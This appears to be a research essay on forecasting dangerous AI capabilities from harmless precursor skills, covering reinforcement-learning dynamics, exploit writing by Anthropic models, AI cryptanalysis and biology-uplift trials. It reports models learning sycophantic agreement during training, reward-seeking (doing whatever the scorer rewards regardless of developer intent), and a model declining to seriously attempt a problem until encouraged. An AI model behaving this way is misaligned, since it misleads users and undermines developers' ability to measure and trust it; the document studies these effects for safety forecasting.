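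This is good evidence that reuse happens, but it would have been hard to use for forecasting. Strengthening the direction in the pretrained model had no visible effect on backtracking, so anyone testing only that model would have dismissed the direction. It was clearly important only once the reasoning model had been trained. In principle, researchers could now look for this direction in other pretrained models and test whether those that have it learn to backtrack sooner.

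### Does reinforcement learning add skills or bring them out?

Ward and colleagues' result bears on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning mostly brings out latent abilities or creates new ones. A developer could discover latent abilities by testing the pretrained model thoroughly, but even perfect tests of that model would miss abilities that reinforcement learning creates later.

Yue and others (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had very many attempts.

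An invented exam shows how this can happen. Suppose it has 100 problems, and the pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving any of them in one attempt. Reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on 60 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40:

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the pretrained model | Solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 54 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 99 | 60 |

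The training made the model far more useful but did not enable it to solve any problem that it could not have solved before. If all reinforcement learning worked this way, a trained model could never solve more problems than its pretrained version solves in very many attempts.

Success after many attempts can come from luck, though. Some mathematics competitions require a whole number from 0 to 999 as the answer. A program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,000 tries, and reinforcement learning could not turn those guesses into a method. Luck is less likely to explain success on programming problems because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

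Researchers at Nvidia replied by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and on a wide range of tasks. On some tasks, the original model never produced a correct solution, however many attempts they gave it, while the trained model succeeded every time. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning can find solutions that are absent from the pretrained model.

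As with the replays of Lenski's experiment, no finite number of failures can prove that an ability was absent. But for a forecaster, an ability that appears once in a trillion attempts is effectively absent. So even if the ability was latent in some technical sense, the Nvidia result is a serious problem for anyone trying to set an upper limit on a future model's abilities by sampling from the present one.

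Later research suggests that the answer depends on what the model could do beforehand. Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, studied models that search for information to answer questions. Reinforcement learning had raised their scores by up to 32 points. The task has four parts: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Selvendran assigned each part to either the original or the trained model, tested all 16 combinations, and calculated how much each part contributed to the gain.

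Better search queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formed answers, more of the gain came from extracting the answer and less from reasoning. Smaller pretrained models gained mainly from a combination of better reasoning and better decisions about when to search. A rise of 30 points can reflect different changes, so a forecaster who treats every rise as new reasoning skill will sometimes be wrong.

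Other evidence indicates that the necessary changes to a network can be small. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that when researchers make small random changes to a pretrained model's weights, many of the resulting models are better at some particular task. The paper's proposed method generates such models, keeps the ones that score best and combines their answers.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that 1% of the change that reinforcement learning makes to a network is enough to reproduce the gains in reasoning. The main part of that change follows a predictable path, so researchers could extrapolate it from early training and reach the final performance with less training. A developer could use the same extrapolation to estimate how well a model will eventually perform its training tasks, but it would not reveal abilities that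 nobody is measuring.

A small change that produces a skill does not prove that the model already had it. A single mutation enabled Lenski's bacteria to live on the citrate in their flasks, which they had been unable to do. It is still useful to know that a small change is enough, because this suggests that someone could bring out the ability with little effort.

### Removing the knowledge

The most direct way to test whether a hazardous capability depends on a precursor is to train models with and without the precursor. O'Brien and colleagues did something close to this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological threats.

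Researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text on hazardous biological topics out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about those topics, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. So general skill at language and science was not enough for models of this size to work out the missing knowledge.

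Two models with similar scores on a capability index can perform very differently in a hazardous subject. Someone who knew what was in their training data could easily predict the difference, so that data may sometimes be a better predictor than any benchmark.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist. Those added safeguards apparently hide knowledge that is still in the network, whereas filtering prevents much of it from forming.

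But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers included it in the prompt, as a search tool might. They still had the general skill of reading a text and applying it. A test of what a model remembers would therefore underestimate what it can do with a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the hazardous subject matter, so their results don't show how much the hazard depends on harmless precursor skills such as general chemistry or programming. Testing that would mean removing one of those skills, which would also damage many useful abilities. A much larger model might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from related science.

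### Which traits spread during training

Animal breeders often change traits that they did not select for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning has similar side effects, and that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes them.

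Each possible answer to a prompt has a certain probability, and an update raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others. Let an answer's growth be its probability after the update divided by its probability before. For any trait that people can recognise in the answers themselves, the equation is:

**Change in the trait's frequency = covariance between the trait and growth**

Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. Suppose 30% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes every flattering answer 1.2 times as likely. Flattery rises from 30% to 36%, and the covariance is 0.06. This can happen even if the reward has nothing to do with flattery, as long as flattering answers happened to earn higher scores for some other reason.

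Soubki and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They trained copies of a small model with suggestions of different accuracy:

| How often the suggestion was right in training | Tendency to follow wrong suggestions afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25%, or no suggestion given | Close to zero |
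| 50%, 75% or 90% | Followed almost every one |

The models came to agree with people more often because agreeing often led to correct answers, although nobody rewarded them for agreement. They continued to agree when people's suggestions were wrong. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured value in every case.

Soubki and colleagues point out that the equation can only describe an update after it happens, because calculating an answer's growth requires the updated model. To forecast a whole run, researchers would also need a theory of how growth itself changes. Such a theory might draw on another of their experiments, in which they picked 15 internal features of a model before training and measured how strongly each was associated with reward. During training, features with a positive association generally became more active and those with a negative association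 less active, but the initial association didn't predict the size of the change.

Apollo Research, which studies how AI systems come to misbehave, is trying to build a theory of this kind. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the scoring system rewards and does it, whether or not its developers intended that.

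Varied training can favor broadly useful habits because they get more practice. If a developer divides 10,000 updates equally among 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 updates' worth of practice, while one that helps with all of them can get 10,000. The post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still take over if the training is varied enough. More varied conditions also gave Karve and Wagner's bacteria more latent traits.

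Reward-seeking is an inclination, but the same reasoning should apply to skills. Planning, finding errors and recovering from failure help with almost any long task, so varied training should strengthen them even if no single task is designed to teach them. Attacking a computer network also requires these skills.

The habits a model learns also depend on how it behaves before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes how a model tries its common behaviours more often, which gives reinforcement learning more chances to strengthen them. Two models could go through identical training and end up with different habits because one habit was slightly more common in the first model at the start. Measuring how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning takes little compute compared with the training itself, and it can be done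 for any behaviour that someone has thought to look for.

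## Hacking and code-breaking: skills that grew out of programming and mathematics

In 2026, AI companies recorded two cases in which a dangerous capability followed a harmless skill. Models that had become good at programming learned to attack software, and models that had become good at mathematics found weaknesses in encryption. Dated documents from both cases let us check who expected what and when.

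### From finding flaws to exploiting them

An attacker usually has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Language models became good at finding flaws before they became good at writing exploits.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The same day, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company reported that the model had found more than 500 serious flaws in publicly available software. They thought models might soon find flaws faster than expert researchers, but made no prediction about exploits.

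On March 6, 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. The researchers then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a test setup without some of the browser's normal protections. The researchers wrote that, given the rate of progress, the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to "last very long".

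On April 7 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reran the Firefox experiment with it and counted 181 working exploits. They wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, although its safety policy did not require this.

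### What the Firefox numbers mean

The April post doesn't say how many attempts the 181 exploits took. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published the same day, describes a formal version of the test with 250 attempts. The researchers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 groups and gave each model five attempts starting from each group. An attempt earned full marks if the model could run any code it liked, and half marks if it gained partial control:

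| Model | Partial control | Full exploit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 239 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 2 | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29 | 181 | 40 |

The March and April tests both left out the sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage an exploit can do. In the formal version, the model also had to judge which of the available flaws was most promising. This difference doesn't affect the table, because all three models took the formal version.

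The 250 attempts are far from independent. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. The newer model, Mythos Preview, exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. Mythos Preview therefore had about 90 times as many successful attempts but exploited only four times as many flaws.

Anthropic also ran the test without the two favourite flaws. Mythos Preview still did best, but Sonnet 4.6, the weakest of the three models, did better than it had on the full test. After reading some of its attempts, the researchers suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had wasted effort on the two flaws because it could recognise that they were the best ones but couldn't exploit them. A test can therefore understate what a weak model can do if the model spends its effort on promising tasks that are too hard for it.

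Other tests that Anthropic reported also show very different jumps between the two models:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 67% (later revised to 74%) | 83% |
| Less serious crashes found from about 7,000 starting points | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers from the same starting points | 0 | 10 |
| Exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
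| Exploits in 250 Firefox attempts | 2 | 181 |

Skill at finding and reproducing flaws rose modestly or roughly doubled, while skill at exploiting them rose at least tenfold. Opus 4.6 resembled a model that lacked only one necessary skill and would succeed at the whole task once it gained that skill.

### Was the March sentence a forecast?

Anthropic had given its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, ten days before the March post appeared. The post's apparent forecast, which came true in 32 days, may therefore have drawn on knowledge of that model. The model had also shown signs of very strong general ability during training, which worried the company enough that it spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely.

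All five researchers who signed the March post also signed the April one. They may not have known in March how well the new model wrote exploits, since the April post describes what they had found "over the past month". Even so, people who could already use the next model, or talk to colleagues who did, were not forecasting in the ordinary sense. The sentence also gave no date or probability, so it would have been hard to disprove.

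The February post came before staff had access, but it was about finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Neither post is good evidence that anyone used models' existing skills to predict the jump in their ability to exploit flaws. Whatever its basis, the March post still gave readers outside Anthropic a useful warning a month before the announcement.

### Signs that outsiders could have used

The clearest public evidence came from a simulated attack on a company network. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a chain of 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole chain, succeeding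 in 3 of 10 attempts.

Suppose that every step has the same chance p of success, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing is then p³², by the same rule as for the 20-step task earlier, and the average progress is:

**Average steps completed = p + p² + p³ + … + p³²**

The value of p that matches each model's average gives its implied chance of finishing:

| Model | Average steps | Implied chance per step | Implied chance of finishing | Actual result |
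|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than calculated, probably because some steps are much harder than others. The calculation still correctly indicates that Opus 4.6 was close to being able to finish, though it never had. The institute had already published a paper with results for models up to Opus 4.6, so a careful reader could have expected one of the next models to complete the attack.

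Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete the institute's beginner tasks. No model could complete its expert tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. The institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

These tests show less about attacks on well-protected organisations. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had gained access to them.

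A test that scores partial progress on exploits would have been an even better guide, but the best one appeared after the jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 milestones. It uses 41 old flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, with the standard protections switched on.

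All the models tested could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress on the intermediate milestones, and only Mythos Preview regularly reached the highest ones, taking full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model took full control under the same conditions, though one did with 2 flaws when it used its developer's private tools. If ExploitBench had existed in February, it would have shown Opus 4.6 reaching intermediate milestones that no earlier model had reached.

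### How far ahead of the trend was Mythos Preview?

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, into a single capability index. According to its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending the line would have put a model this strong in about November 2026, but Mythos Preview arrived in April.

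OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the line, by about three months (1 to 5). Models from two companies were ahead, which may mean that progress had sped up in general. If so, some of Mythos Preview's seven-month lead was not specific to that model.

The model also improved during development. Some published scores come from an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5 at these tasks, while the version that outside organisations received in April was much stronger. In the AI Security Institute's evaluation, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated attack, which targeted industrial equipment. Epoch AI reports that the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer who tested only the early version would have badly underestimated the finished model.

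Another measure showed hardly any jump. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and counted how much money each model could steal in a simulation. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Since late 2025 the total had been doubling every 0.7 months, so that lead equals about 17 days of progress at that rate. But Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, so the test could hardly have shown a bigger lead.

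Epoch AI considers the evidence on finding flaws unclear. Among 21 large organisations, serious flaws reported rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so a large part of the rise may have come from more searching. Opus 4.6 might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The curl project, whose code many other programs use to transfer data, is a useful test of Mythos Preview because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages at this task were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious.

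It is harder to tell whether later models returned to the trend. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, two months after Mythos Preview. On a test of complete attacks, it scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described the new model's overall lead over Mythos Preview on security tasks as modest. Mythos 5 needed to add two months' worth of ordinary progress to stay seven months ahead of the trend, and a modest gain could be more or less than that.

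Two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, "meet or exceed" Mythos 5 on Anthropic's security tests, but that description is too vague to place them on Epoch AI's line. So progress continued without another jump as large as April's, which would let the old trend gradually catch up. In May, Cheng and colleagues also made the testable forecast that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

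### Did Anthropic train the skill directly?

Anthropic says it trained its model for programming and reasoning, and the model turned out to be able to write exploits. If so, the case looks like exaptation. A rival explanation is that Anthropic deliberately used large-scale reinforcement learning on security tasks.

The rival explanation is plausible because security tasks suit reinforcement learning unusually well. Checking whether an exploit works is much easier than writing one, so software can score the attempts. Models can practise on plenty of public software, and Anthropic had already built exercises of this kind to test its models for safety. Mythos Preview also improved most in security and programming, as it would if Anthropic had concentrated its training there.

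This evidence is all circumstantial, and Anthropic's statement contradicts it. General ability also seems to have jumped. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its own index of overall capability, and the line leading to Mythos Preview was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the researchers placed the break between them. They attributed the change to advances by human researchers but did not describe those advances. The estimate relies on few models and few sufficiently hard benchmarks, though, and a general advance doesn't rule out extra training in security.

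The two explanations overlap, because practice at repairing software also helps a model attack it. Anthropic wrote that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. Because its statement includes the word "explicitly", readers can't tell from it how many of the training tasks involved security in some way.

An outside auditor could largely settle whether a model's hacking skill was a by-product of learning to program by reading the list of training tasks and counting those that involve security. The auditor could also test copies of the model that the company saved during training. If skill at exploits rose steadily along with programming scores, it was probably a by-product, but if it rose only once security tasks entered the training, those tasks were probably the cause. The strongest test would be to continue training one saved copy twice,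 once with the security tasks and once without, and compare the results.

The answer matters for forecasting other companies' models. If the skill was a by-product, every developer whose models program equally well should soon have it, and ordinary programming benchmarks give good early warning. If it came from direct training, those benchmarks might not detect it. A company with a weaker general model could then catch up quickly by copying the training, and the best warning would come from knowing what each company has chosen to train its models to do.

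### From mathematics to code-breaking

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and seem hard to solve. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product seems to take impractically long. benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that mathematicians have hardly ever proved that such a problem must be hard. They trust these problems because nobody has found an easy solution, though a better mathematician might still find one.

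Several of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in the spring of 2026 were in cryptographic software, where programmers had implemented a sound method incorrectly. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the same model had also found weaknesses in cryptographic methods themselves.

Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, the designers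 confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from the US government's selection process.

The other results concerned ciphers, which scramble a message by repeating the same operation for many rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to judge how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved several of these attacks:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds in the full cipher | Result |
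|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, the most widely used | 7 | 10 | 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but still impractical |
| LEA | 13 | 24 | Recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 | 32 | Practical recovery of the key |

The number of rounds broken works as a graded score, like the milestones in ExploitBench, because it shows progress long before the full cipher is in danger. It can also cause false alarms, since human researchers had been improving attacks on shortened versions of AES for years and the full cipher is still secure.

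Mythos Preview's improved AES attack depended on elicitation as well as skill. At first, the model would not seriously attempt the problem because it judged that nobody could improve on the known attacks. It found the improved attack after a researcher told it to look for new ideas and sent a few more encouraging messages over the following days. If Anthropic had stopped after the first attempts, it would have recorded that the model lacked the ability.

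Checking the AES attack then took two people nearly a month, much longer than the model took to discover it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why checking times vary so much. Anyone can confirm a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running it to see whether it recovers the key. An attack that is faster only in theory requires a proof, and even if a computer checks the proof, an expert must check that it proves the right statement. Observers who track this ability will therefore hear of some advances much later than others.

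In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and the companies said the public faces no immediate threat. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, but they urged everyone to switch quickly to newer standards that rely on different mathematics. They planned to move their own systems by mid-2027.

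### Who forecast the cryptographic findings?

Anthropic's July post contains the best forecast on record. In it, Anthropic linked the HAWK and AES results to the model's mathematical ability and warned that widely used ciphers might have important weaknesses that language models would "soon be able to discover". Anthropic also described the two attacks as the strongest it had found so far, which made clear what it already knew, as the March post on Firefox had not. The statement of December 5 came just over four months later.

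Mythos Preview had already broken weaker systems before the July warning, so the warning was closer to early detection of code-breaking than to a prediction from a harmless precursor. Anthropic pointed out that AI models had recently solved several open problems in mathematics, but it connected this to code-breaking after its model had attacked HAWK. Forecasting from the precursor would have meant warning about cryptography when AI models solved the first of those problems.

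Others made the connection publicly in the autumn. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that public-key encryption, which protects private messages and web browsing, depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. By October, the cryptographer Matthew Green had warned that AI could become far better than people at breaking ciphers. *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) was more optimistic, because cryptographers tend to build in large safety margins.

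The December statement doesn't show which of them was right. AI found weaknesses in systems that people rely on, as Pimpale and Green had feared, but the lack of any immediate threat fits Schneier's view. None of the three gave a probability or named a system and a date, so each could have claimed some support from nearly any outcome short of disaster.

The forecasts became bolder in late November. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and that some of the new algorithms would break systems already in use. His first claim was correct. The second goes further than the companies' statement, in which they mention weaknesses but not a complete break.

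On November 30, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that many cryptographers had already been briefed on a different Anthropic result, about some of the mathematics behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The companies later said that this result was unrelated to the weaknesses they announced in December. But because briefings and rumours were circulating, a correct prediction from late November is weak evidence that anyone can forecast code-breaking from skill at mathematics.

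Some well-informed people doubted the rumours. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to suspect that the companies were not holding back breakthroughs in encryption. On December 1, *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) called the talk irresponsible rumour-mongering. On December 5, the companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses and restricted access to them.

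Nobody can calculate how much warning the July post gave, because the companies have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. The warning was shorter than the four months between the two announcements. OpenAI may have found its weaknesses before July 28, in which case the post gave no warning of them.

Secrecy also makes a precursor harder to track. In October Birch noticed that cryptography was missing from a list of 376 mathematical papers that OpenAI had released. He looked for evidence of AI progress on the mathematics behind encryption in everyday use, and concluded that there had been some, but "not yet where it matters most". Until December, outsiders could not tell whether cryptography was missing because the models were poor at it, because OpenAI had not tried it, or because OpenAI had found something too dangerous to publish.

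## Biological risk: expert forecasts and trials with novices

Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was dangerous without anyone having to learn a new skill. Biology is different for now, because someone has to work with living material in a laboratory, often for weeks. The usual precursor here is a high score on a written biology test, which is a useful warning only if high-scoring models help untrained people do laboratory work.

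### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Virologists spend much of their time working out why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) uses written questions to measure how well a person or a model can do this. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists, who drew many of the questions from problems in their own experiments. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the team behind the test, it has 322 questions. Many include images, and the team tried to choose questions that people could not easily answer with a web search.

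Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Random guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. Experts averaged only 22%, even with internet access and 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a model can beat most experts while getting most of the questions wrong.

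In April 2025 the test's developers compared several models with virologists who had answered questions from their own specialities:

| Model | Percentile among the virologists |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53rd |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75th |
| o1 | 89th |
| o3 | 95th |

Anthropic also found that its Claude models went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

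AI models' scores on a companion test, about laboratory work with human pathogens, have kept rising. Experts averaged 31% on it, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 averaged 41%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives a score of 61% for the model Beam, the highest of 13 models.

Researchers disagree about what these scores mean for safety. The VCT's developers called it a reasonable proxy for useful skill in virology and argued in AI Frontiers that public access to such models raises biological risk by orders of magnitude. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, which falls short of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

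### When forecasters expected models to match virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

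Most participants expected an AI model to first match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late. The institute thinks that by then models had probably also passed a second milestone, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

The forecasters might have been more accurate if they had seen the VCT scores, because GPT-4o, released a year before o3, already outscored about half of the specialists. But the test's developers published those scores only after the survey.

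The participants also estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team by early 2026. This is a likelihood ratio of about 5, so the experts saw a top VCT score as a fairly strong warning sign, though they still thought such an epidemic was unlikely.

These two numbers also limit how likely the match could have seemed beforehand. The overall risk is an average over the two possibilities:

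**0.3% = P(match) × 1.5% + P(no match) × risk without a match**

If the chance of a match was 10%, the risk without one would be about 0.17%. If it was 20%, the risk without a match would be zero, and a higher chance would make it negative. A forecaster who gave both numbers must therefore have thought a match by early 2026 fairly unlikely. Group medians need not be consistent with each other in this way, but the result agrees with the dates most participants gave.

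Only the forecast of the date can be scored. An epidemic with a 0.3% chance each year happens about once every 330 years, and one with a 1.5% chance about once every 67 years, so a few years without an epidemic would not show which estimate was better.

### Novices with AI on written tests

A high score shows what a model knows, but a novice using the model must also ask the right questions and recognise bad answers. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours, and compared their results with and without AI. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the experts' 22%.

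Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is between three and four times as high.

The VCT result comes from ten people, who answered the written questions while alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 participants did programming tasks, and only they were randomly assigned to groups. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice would lack.

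On many of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who used AI. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49%, novices with AI 25% and experts 33%. Novices could often have done better by copying the model's answer, so their scores on written tests largely reflect how well the model can answer the questions.

Novices did no better with AI on one long virology task, scoring 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper needed for the task, and suspect that AI would otherwise have helped by finding it.

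### Novices with AI in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices doing physical laboratory work with AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Earlier trials of hands-on work were small pilots or lasted only a short time.

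Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks and no human help. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles, which together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tested basic measurement skills. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

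Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The difference from the written tests is large, although both studies used models of the same generation:

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Written test on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
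| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished. If the success rate without AI is 6.6%, the confidence interval allows a rate with AI between about 1.6% and 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that at the low rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

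Other measurements suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

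The researchers did not plan this combined analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Even its upper limit, 2.62, is well below the improvement on the VCT, which was more than fivefold. In mid-2025, anyone judging by the improvement on the written test would have greatly overestimated how much AI would help a novice in the laboratory.

### How well people forecast the trial

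Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. The median forecasts were:

| Forecasters | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
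| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to both results, while virologists greatly overestimated how well beginners would do in a laboratory. The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. All three groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

The virologists' forecasts look better if we consider only how much they expected AI to help. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Using a combined model, Hong and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.32 on the core tasks, though with a wide interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists may have judged fairly well how much AI would help but misjudged how hard their own work is for a beginner.

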